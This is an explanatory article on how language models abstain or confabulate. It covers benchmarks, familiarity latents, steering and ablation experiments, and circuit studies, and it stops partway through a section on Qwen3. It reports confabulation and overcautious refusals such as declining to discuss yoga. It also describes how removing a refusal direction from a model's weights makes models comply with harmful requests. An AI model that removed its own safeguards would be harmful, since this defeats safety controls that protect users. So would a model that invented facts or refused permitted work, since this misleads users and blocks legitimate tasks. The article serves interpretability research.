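# "I don't know" directions in language models, and what removing them does to hallucination

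## Abstention, confabulation and directions inside a model

Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one. This procedure doesn't make a model stop when it has no information on a subject, because some next token is always the most likely. Yet many models output "I don't know" in response to some questions that go beyond their training data. Researchers have linked part of this behaviour to directions in the models' internal activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes on the way to each token. Strengthening or removing such a direction can change how often a model declines to answer and how often it makes something up.

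Suppose a user asks a language model, "At which university did the botanist Oswin Trellevane teach?", when no such botanist ever lived. The model may correctly answer that he didn't exist. It may abstain, with an output such as "I don't know" or "I have no information about this person". Or it may confabulate by naming a university, perhaps adding some dates and the title of a monograph. A confabulation is a fluent, confident answer that is false and that the model had no knowledge to support. It is one kind of hallucination, a wider term that also covers errors such as misreporting a document the user has supplied.

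A model with no information about Trellevane has better grounds for saying "I don't know" than for denying that such a botanist existed, because it could equally lack information about an obscure botanist who did live. Experimenters like to use invented names because they can be confident that no training text covered them. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about concepts that do not exist, gives some evidence that a model's behaviour on these concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones. This partly addresses the concern that a made-up botanist is a poor stand-in for a forgotten one.

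### What counts as abstention

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as "the refusal to answer a query" and gives three grounds for it. The query may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what anyone could know, the model may have too little confidence in its answer, or answering may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. In the survey's formal definition, a system scores the prompt x and a candidate response y from 0 to 1 on answerability, confidence and alignment with human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and returns y if all three are 1. The designer chooses a rule for the cases in between.

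The study of hallucination needs a definition of abstention that excludes safety refusals. In a safety refusal, the model declines because fulfilling the request would be harmful or against policy. It may well have the information, as when it declines to explain how to build a bomb. Abstention in the narrower sense means declining because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. Both can produce the same reply ("I can't help with that"), so a test has to distinguish them. The benchmark *Know2Guess* (2026) has the model label each response as an answer, a "don't know" or a policy refusal, and instructs it to reserve the last label for genuine policy or safety restrictions.

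A hedged answer such as "Probably Leiden, though I'm not certain" still commits the model to Leiden, so a grader can mark it right or wrong. A clarifying question such as "Do you mean the botanist or the painter?" postpones the answer until the user gives more information. Some benchmarks nevertheless count heavily qualified answers or clarifying questions as abstention, so abstention rates from different studies are seldom directly comparable.

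Even the narrow sense covers two situations. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) sorts questions into those a model answers correctly, those it answers wrongly although an answer exists, and those that have no answer. Measuring how well supported the model's answer is is not enough to identify the unanswerable questions, which requires a different signal. This pattern held in five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

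Models can also respond to a question by denying its premise. *DeclineCraft* (2026) counts these denials separately from abstentions, on questions about pages newer than the models' training data. The pages are real, so a model that denies what they describe is making a false statement, whereas "I don't know" would be true. When the models had to work from memory, 32.4% of responses denied the premise, and 9 of the 14 model families did this more often than they abstained. After a single document search, the share was 13.8%, and only two families still denied the premise more often than they abstained.

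### How reliably models abstain

Two rates describe a model's behaviour. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, start from a set D⁺ of questions on which a model should abstain and a set D⁻ of questions that have answers:

abstention rate = (abstentions on D⁺) / (size of D⁺)

over-abstention rate = (abstentions on D⁻) / (size of D⁻)

A model that abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and on 10 of 100 answerable ones has an abstention rate of 0.6 and an over-abstention rate of 0.1. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that declined every question would have a perfect abstention rate of 1. Strictly, over-abstention means abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly, so 0.1 is somewhat too high if some of those 10 abstentions replaced wrong answers.

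*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of the first rate, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions across 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, some are subjective, and some concern events after the model's training. In others the user's intent is unclear or a necessary fact is missing, as when someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark also counts caveats and pointing out what is wrong with the question as abstention. A small language model labelled the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time.

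Abstention across the 20 models ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions without known answers to almost none on a set of medical questions. Size made little difference, and Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out a long chain of thought before answering, reduced abstention. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill (70 billion parameters) and s1.1 (32 billion), showed an average drop in abstention of 24% compared with the models they were built from. Longer chains of thought raised s1.1's accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell, and it often invented the missing fact and carried on. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is the reward used in training, which favours definite answers. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that described when to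 abstain helped both kinds of model, with little loss of precision.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers still use the benchmark: *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) draws on 8,220 of its prompts, 44.7% of them unanswerable. For the leading models of late 2026, though, the better evidence is AA-Omniscience, a test by the company Artificial Analysis. All its questions have answers, so it measures whether a model abstains when its own knowledge runs out. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics. The models work without tools, under an instruction that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the two main scores are:

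net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. At launch in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of questions correctly, tied for the highest share of any model, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

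Scores have risen a great deal since, even though the October 2026 version dropped the easiest questions. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 got 68% of questions right, more than any other model, so its net score implies that it got about 22% wrong, or roughly 70% of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it got about 59% right and under 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 thus gave about nine more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but almost five times as many wrong ones.

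Among the strongest models, how much a model can recall is a poor guide to how readily it abstains. The article *Behold Mythos!* reported the same split for Fable 5.1's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on accuracy and 15th on avoiding hallucination. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, within the margin of error. A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model can get one by declining nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the October version, 4%, but in an earlier snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* the small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, 1%.

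### Directions in the residual stream

A model that fails to abstain may still contain the information that should have made it abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain explicitly when it isn't. Checking this claim requires looking at the models' activations.

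Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that process all the tokens of a text together. For each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back:

x(next layer) = x + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at its own position. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers per position.

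Much interpretability research assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. If r is a unit vector in that direction, the dot product r·x measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation x. This assumption has to be tested for each concept, and there are three common ways to look for a concept's direction.

Difference in means is the simplest way to find a direction. The researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations on each, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. The direction also includes anything else that separates the two sets, so the prompts need careful matching. Itai and colleagues pair questions that differ in a single slot, such as "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" (no such novel exists) and the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. They take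 the activations at the last token of each question and compute each direction from 64 pairs.

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations x as input. It learns a weight vector w and a threshold from labeled examples, such as answerable and unanswerable questions, and predicts the label by comparing w·x to the threshold. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but not that the model uses it.

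A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers infer what it tracks from the texts that activate it. Some latents are active when a prompt names a person the model does not recognise.

### Steering and ablation

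To find out whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers change the activations along it and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple m of the direction, and a negative m subtracts it:

x' = x + m r

Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

x' = x − (r·x) r

A two-dimensional example shows how ablation and steering differ. Let x = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The component of x along r is r·x = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6r = (1.56, 2.08) and gives (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along r. Steering with m = −2 subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6) and gives (1.8, −0.6), which still has a component of 0.6 along r.

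Steering moves every activation by the same amount, while ablation removes whatever component along r each activation has. Ablation therefore leaves an activation with no component along r, such as (0.8, −0.6), unchanged, while steering with m = −2 moves it to (−0.4, −2.2). Its component along r is then −2, which may be further than the model's own computation ever goes. This is why large values of m can make the text break down into repetition. If an activation points away from abstention, with a component of −1, ablation raises that component to 0, which moves the activation towards abstention. Ablating an abstention direction and subtracting it can therefore have different effects on the same model, and even opposite effects on some questions.

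The two also differ in where researchers usually apply them. They often steer at a single layer, and later layers may then write the direction back into the residual stream. Ablation at every layer and every token position rules that out. The same result is available as a permanent change to the model. Every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W' = W − r rᵀ W

after which its output has no component along r, whatever its input. Suppose that x = (3, 1) came from two writes, (1, 2) and (2, −1). With r removed, they become (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.76, −1.32), which add up to (1.44, −1.08), the ablated vector from before. This edit, weight orthogonalisation, turns an experiment on activations into a modified model that anyone with the weights can run.

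### Where the method came from

These tools took their present form in work on safety refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each token after the instruction. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that best switched refusal off when ablated and on when added, with the least other change.

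A single direction in each model was enough to control refusal. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but with the direction ablated they refused far fewer and produced unsafe text. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. After the direction was removed from its weights, Qwen 14B complied with 84.3% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 9.5%. After the same change, Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% under its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities, apart from a drop in truthfulness.

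Arditi and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and also used a second model to judge whether the output was harmful. They found the refusal direction by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, which leaves open whether the same direction affects whether a model says "I don't know" when asked about a botanist who never existed.

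## Signals that a name is familiar

A model can abstain on the Trellevane question for the right reason only if its activations differ between names it has information about and names it doesn't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for that difference in the SAE latents of three base models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have been trained only to continue text, without the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. The researchers found some latents that are active almost only on names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active almost only on names it can't.

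### Finding the latents

The entities were 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. Each had attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. Ferrando and colleagues turned these attributes into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the model complete them. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest.

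Whether an entity is "known" therefore depends on the model, and a film can be known to the 9B model but not to the 2B one. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that some labels are wrong. A model might guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or know a lot about a song but none of the listed attributes.

Next they read the residual stream at the last token of each name. A name can span several tokens, and early attention heads gather its parts into the last one. They decomposed these activations with public collections of SAEs that cover every layer, Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Llama. For each latent they computed f(known), the share of known entities on which it was active, and f(unknown), the same share for unknown entities. The difference is the separation score:

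separation score for unknown entities = f(unknown) − f(known)

A latent's score for unknown entities is the fraction of unknown entities it is active on minus the fraction of known ones. Its score for known entities is the same difference with the opposite sign. For example, a latent that is active on 70 of 100 unknown entities and 10 of 100 known ones scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for unknown entities. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then stayed roughly level.

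Ferrando and colleagues looked for general detectors, because a latent could score high on songs and be useless for cities. They scored each latent separately on players, films, cities and songs, and picked the one whose lowest score was highest. A latent that scores 0.5 on all four types therefore ranks above one that scores 0.9 on three of them and 0.1 on cities. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of tokens in random text. This gave them one known-entity latent and one unknown-entity latent per model.

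In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-entity latent on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player), "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Changing one word of a famous title was enough to switch from one latent to the other. As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues tried the titles of 283 songs that came out after the models' knowledge cutoff:

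| Share of new songs on which the latent was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The pattern goes the expected way in all three models, but in the two Gemma models the unknown-entity latent missed almost half of the songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, since songwriters reuse titles and common phrases.

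Another possible explanation is that the latents only track how predictable the text is. After "Michael", the token "Jordan" is easy to predict, whereas the last token of an unknown name usually isn't. Ferrando and colleagues argued against this explanation because, on a large sample of web text, the latents' activations had correlations of at most 0.07 with the probability that the model had given to the current token. This evidence is weaker than it looks for the known-entity latent. In Gemma 2 2B, that latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a signal that is nearly always zero can't correlate strongly with something that varies across all tokens. If the latent were simply on or off, its correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens that activate it are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The same model's unknown-entity latent had a correlation of zero,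 so predictability is a less likely explanation for that latent.

### How the latents affect recall

Facts about a named entity reach the answer through attention. At the position where the model is about to write the answer, each attention head computes a query vector q. It also computes a key vector k for every position so far, and it gives position j the weight

weight(j) = exp(q·k(j)) / (sum of exp(q·k(i)) over all positions i)

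The head then copies information from each position in proportion to its weight. If there are only two positions, the name with q·k = 3 and another with q·k = 1, the name gets 88% of the weight. If something lowers the name's q·k to 1, its weight falls to 50%, and the head copies much less information about the entity.

Ferrando and colleagues found the attention heads that retrieve an entity's attributes. They copied activations from a run on a known entity into a run on an unknown one and measured how far this restored the known entity's answer. Two heads in Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20, mattered for all four entity types. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the first promoted "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and the second promoted "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads gave more weight to the last token of a name when the entity was known.

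Ferrando and colleagues propose that the entity latents change the name's keys. Steering with the unknown-entity latent at the last token of the name lowered these heads' attention to it, even for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent raised it. On 100 prompts, they compared these effects with those of steering with ten random latents. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than all ten in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and more than seven in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-ranked unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine.

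This explains how a model might fail to retrieve facts about an unfamiliar name, but not why it would abstain. A model that retrieves nothing about Wilson Brown can still complete "was born in" with a plausible American city, so some further step has to turn the missing information into "I don't know". However, Ferrando and colleagues did find that steering along the same latents moves the chat models between answering and abstaining.

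### Asking the model directly

They also tested whether the latents affect what a model outputs about its own knowledge. The prompt was "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", with other entity types and names substituted. They measured the logit of "Yes" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) minus the logit of "No". In Gemma 2 2B this difference was positive even for unknown entities, so the model leaned towards "Yes" whether or not it had any information about the entity. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this lean for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it slightly for unknown ones. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern.

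The latents thus have some influence on what a model reports knowing, but asking it "Do you know X?" is a poor substitute for reading the latents. *Do I Know This Entity?* concludes that the latents suggest "models might have self-knowledge", though its abstract in the programme of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the stronger wording "models can have self-knowledge". The lean towards "Yes" on unknown entities fits "might" better.

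### Whether the model relies on the latents

Steering shows that a latent can change a model's behaviour when pushed hard, but not that it has much effect at its normal values. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested whether it does, using the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and the two latents that Ferrando and colleagues had picked, in layers 13 and 15. They first confirmed on 800 held-out entities that the latents detect what they should, with an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

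Steering with the unknown-entity latent at the original strength also worked, raising abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. Che and Li count a denial that the entity exists as abstention. But this steering pushes the latent beyond any value it took on the unedited prompts. When they set it to a high but natural value (roughly the 95th percentile) at the last token of the name, abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to the extreme value at that single token added 12 points, which suggests that much of the original effect came from also editing the tokens after the name.

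In a second test, Che and Li matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 about unknown ones. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown ones. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value from each unknown question into its known partner reproduced 12% of this gap, and copying in the other direction removed 7% of it. The figures for the known-entity latent were 5% and 20%. None of the four effects was distinguishable from zero, but 148 pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect.

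The fault could lie with the two SAE latents or with the whole idea of a familiarity signal, so Che and Li repeated the copying at the same token with a difference-in-means direction between known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this direction's values reproduced 89% of the gap, but removing them eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, installing them reproduced 27% and removing them eliminated 61%. The Llama result would make sense if the direction is nearly enough to cause abstention but other components carry the same information, so the model abstains almost as often without it. The criticism therefore applies more to the published latents than to the claim that something at the end of a name influences abstention.

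In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the same chat model, using 50 questions about invented entities ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and 50 about real ones. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but adding the difference-in-means direction between the sets to the activations made the model fabricate more. An SAE latent that was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones had no effect on abstention, even at 50 times its usual strength. The original steering result thus depends on the choice of latent as well as the steering strength.

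### A familiar name, a known entity and a known fact

"The model knows Michael Jordan" can mean that the name is familiar, that the model has facts about the man, or that it has the particular fact a user wants. These come apart in ordinary questions:

| Question | Is the name familiar? | Does the model have facts about the entity? | Does it have the fact in question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Michael Joordan born? | No | Yes, under the right spelling | Very likely |
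| Who taught Michael Jordan in first grade? | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Where was the player Wilson Brown born? | Its parts are, the whole isn't | No | No |

A model that abstained exactly when a name was unfamiliar would get only the last question right. It would abstain on the first, when it should correct the spelling and give the birthplace, and it would make up a teacher for the second.

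Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity latent is active on the misspelt name "Michael Joordan", one of their own examples. Che and Li came close to testing this case more generally by asking the same question under a common and a rare name, as in "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?". Over 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. The model had the facts but didn't always retrieve them when given the rare name. Copying the full residual stream from the end of the common name into the rare-name prompt recovered nearly all of the gain (10.6 points). Copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none of it (−0.2 points), so the latent registers that a name is familiar but doesn't carry the facts or cause the model to retrieve them.

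Word order matters when a prompt is about an obscure fact concerning a famous person or film, because attention only reaches back to earlier positions. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the activations at the end of the title are the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the director or the second assistant editor. A latent at that position therefore can't reflect whether the model knows the requested fact.

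Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared name familiarity with answer accuracy in four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The models had 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for a one-sentence description of one of 504 entities, which were famous, real but obscure, or invented. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. But of 42 famous athletes, the models, from smallest to largest, described 0, 2, 10 and 19 correctly in all five attempts. The small models typically identified the athlete and then added achievements that never happened, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. The grading was harsh because it also penalised answers that hit a length limit. Under a more lenient rubric the counts were 6, 16,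 24 and 33, so accuracy still rose steeply with model size while the probe's AUROC barely changed.

Fame doesn't predict confabulation in a simple way. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models wrongly prefer famous names by asking them to choose between the right scientist and a wrong candidate. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those than on the rest. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.2% when it wasn't. The paper's explanation is that models follow associations between a person and a particular field, award or institution, even when a condition in the question rules that person out. A signal of how familiar the name is overall would miss such errors.

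Familiarity signals work best on unknown people with common names. "Wilson" and "Brown" are both ordinary, but the latent responds to the combination. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), which reused the method to make models forget chosen entities, likewise built its unknown set from synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez". Detectors may, however, be picking up on something odd about invented names. Galeone and colleagues could tell invented from real entities with 83% accuracy from the length of the name's input vector alone, before any layer had processed it. Brzezinka's real but obscure athletes address this concern because they have ordinary Polish names. Measures of how concentrated MLP neuron activity was separated the obscure athletes from famous ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. The same measures separated obscure athletes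 from invented ones less well (0.70 to 0.82), so oddness probably accounts for some of the signal, but not most of it.

Familiarity is harder to judge when a person shares a famous name. If someone asks "Where did Michael Jordan, the dentist from Leeds, train?", the description comes after the name, so the activations on the name are the same as they would be for the basketball player. The model can correct for this only at later positions.

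### Estimating knowledge before an answer

If familiarity is too coarse, a researcher can try to estimate how much the model has stored. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, did this for whole entities, some months before the work on latents. They gave models the prompt "This document describes", followed by a name, and averaged the residual stream at the name's last token over three layers about three quarters of the way up. A probe called KEEN turned the resulting vector z into a score between 0 and 1:

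score = sigmoid(θ·z)

Gottesman and Geva trained the weights θ to predict the share of questions about an entity that the model would answer correctly. The data covered 3,472 entities, with about five questions each. Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the predicted score had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy on new entities, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for Wikipedia page views, so fame is a weak guide to what a model has stored. Models also hedged more on entities with low scores. When Gottesman and Geva trained a Llama 2 model further on Wikipedia articles about some of the entities, those entities' scores rose.

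KEEN gives one score per entity, so it can't distinguish between questions about the same person. Pythia 12B, an open model, answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly. Even a perfectly accurate KEEN score of 0.67 would not show which questions the model got wrong. Predicting that requires an estimate based on the whole question.

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) defines query-level uncertainty, U(x), as a measure that depends only on the question x. Most earlier measures, U(x, y), score a particular answer y after the model has written it. The paper counts a question as within a model's knowledge if the model gets it right when it always picks the most probable next token. The method appends a request to respond only "Yes" or "No" on whether the model can answer accurately. It then measures P(YES), the probability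 of "Yes" when "Yes" and "No" are the only options, without generating any text.

The final layer at the last token gives one such value, but the same calculation works on the residual stream at any layer l and token n. Chen and colleagues combine these into a score they call Internal Confidence:

IC = sum over n and l of w(n, l) × P(YES at token n, layer l)

The weights w are largest at the last token and last layer and fall with distance d in proportion to exp(−d²). A value one step away counts for 37% as much, and a value two steps away counts for 2%. The method needs no training. The table shows averages over two sets of factual questions and one set of school mathematics questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

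| Model | AUROC, P(YES) | AUROC, Internal Confidence | Calibration error, P(YES) | Calibration error, Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.598 | 0.598 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.555 | 0.642 | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.609 | 0.671 | 20.3 | 16.8 |

Internal Confidence helped the two larger models. Chen and colleagues write that it also consistently lowers calibration error, but the error rose for Phi-3-mini. The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. With Qwen2.5 14B on the mathematics questions, it took 0.3 seconds per question and reached an AUROC of 0.668, while the best method that scores a finished answer took 25 seconds and reached 0.685.

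These AUROCs are far below the near-perfect figures for familiar against invented names. The two aren't directly comparable, because a famous name is easy to tell from an invented one, and Internal Confidence has no training data to learn from. But Brzezinka's results within a single set of athletes also suggest a gap. Probes that separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly gave erratic results when separating the famous athletes a model described correctly from those it got wrong. The highest AUROC was 0.93, in the 11B model, which Brzezinka treats as only suggestive because the test covered just 42 athletes. Some other results were no better than choosing a layer by chance would produce.

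In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using activations taken after the question and before the answer, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other factual datasets, more accurately than the confidence the models expressed in words. Long reasoning makes the prediction harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, at its high reasoning setting, reached an AUROC of only 0.64 for whether the model would succeed. A small nonlinear network recovered part of the drop, reaching 0.76.

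### Other languages

Most of this work uses English prompts. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained probes in eight languages, mainly on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to separate questions with true premises from questions with false ones, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" As in the English work, the signal was clearest in the middle and upper-middle layers, where probes also transferred best between languages. At the best layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate on English and 79% on Khmer, while probes trained on Khmer also did well on other languages. A linear map from one language's activations to another's closed most of the gap. Questions about nonexistent entities, in five languages, showed a similar structure.

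The models made little use of this signal in their answers. The chat version of Qwen2.5 7B handled 31% of the false-premise questions correctly in English and 20% in Vietnamese. A hint that the premise might be false raised these figures to 42% and 44%. The Bielik models almost never abstained or hedged. Brzezinka had another model check 2,520 of their answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented people, and it found two abstentions and one hedged answer.

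## Whether a model answers or abstains by default

A signal for unfamiliar names prevents confabulation only if it is connected to the output, and in the Bielik models it was connected very weakly. Researchers have given two accounts of this connection. In the first, a chat model abstains by default and recognising a name switches abstention off, so the model confabulates when it recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. In the second, the model answers by default and something about the question has to trigger abstention, so the model confabulates when nothing triggers it.

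A simple formula shows what "default" means here:

abstention score = b − recognition + trigger

The model abstains if the score is above zero. The constant b is the score when neither signal is present, so the model abstains by default if b is positive and answers by default if b is negative. Suppose one model has b = 2 and a recognition signal that subtracts 5 on famous names, and another has b = −3 and a trigger that adds 5 on unfamiliar names. Both score −3 on Michael Jordan and 2 on Oswin Trellevane, so both answer about Jordan and abstain on Trellevane. They behave differently only when a researcher removes a signal. Without recognition, the first model scores 2 on Jordan and abstains. Without the trigger, the second scores −3 on Trellevane and makes up a university.

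### An abstaining default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best evidence for an abstaining default comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied it with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that, like an SAE, splits the model's computation into many sparsely active features. The transcoder also estimates how strongly each feature activates or inhibits features in later layers. They used these estimates to draw attribution graphs, each of which maps the features that led to a single output token.

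One prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin plays and requested a one-word answer. No well-known athlete has that name, and the model responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. When the same model received plain text to continue, without the conversation format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

In the attribution graph for the apology, features related to sport pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features are active when the assistant corrects a user's premise or reports having too little information. Much of their input came from features that are active on nearly any prompt in the format of a conversation, so the format itself makes b positive in the formula. Unfamiliar-name features also contributed input. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first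 names activated the unfamiliar-name features, so these too may be active for any name unless something inhibits them.

When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive. Features specific to Jordan had activated a group of known-entity and known-answer features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features.

Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly. When they strengthened the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". This second experiment separates the two accounts because it suppresses the model's recognition of a famous name. A model that answers by default would have named a wrong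 sport, so the result supports an abstaining default, though the effect was inconsistent. Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model abstain.

The researchers also examined a false answer that the model gave without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it abstained. None of the known-answer features were active on the Batson prompt, and the more strongly the researchers activated them, the more the model hallucinated. On the Karpathy prompt, several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially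 inhibited these known-entity and known-answer features, the model abstained.

So the model confabulated because Karpathy's name was familiar, although it couldn't reliably link him to a particular paper. A signal about the whole person can be expected to fail this way, as with the question about who taught Michael Jordan in first grade.

The evidence comes from a handful of prompts in one model, so it can't show how many of that model's false answers arise this way. The changes were also large compared with the features' normal activations, which is the problem Che and Li found with steering in Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have captured only part of the mechanism.

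### An answering default in Qwen3

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a model with nearly the opposite behaviour. Kazei asked three small chat models 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concerned well-known facts, 153 obscure facts that probably appeared in the training data, and 488 events after the training cutoff. One of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, graded every response as correct, wrong or an abstention.

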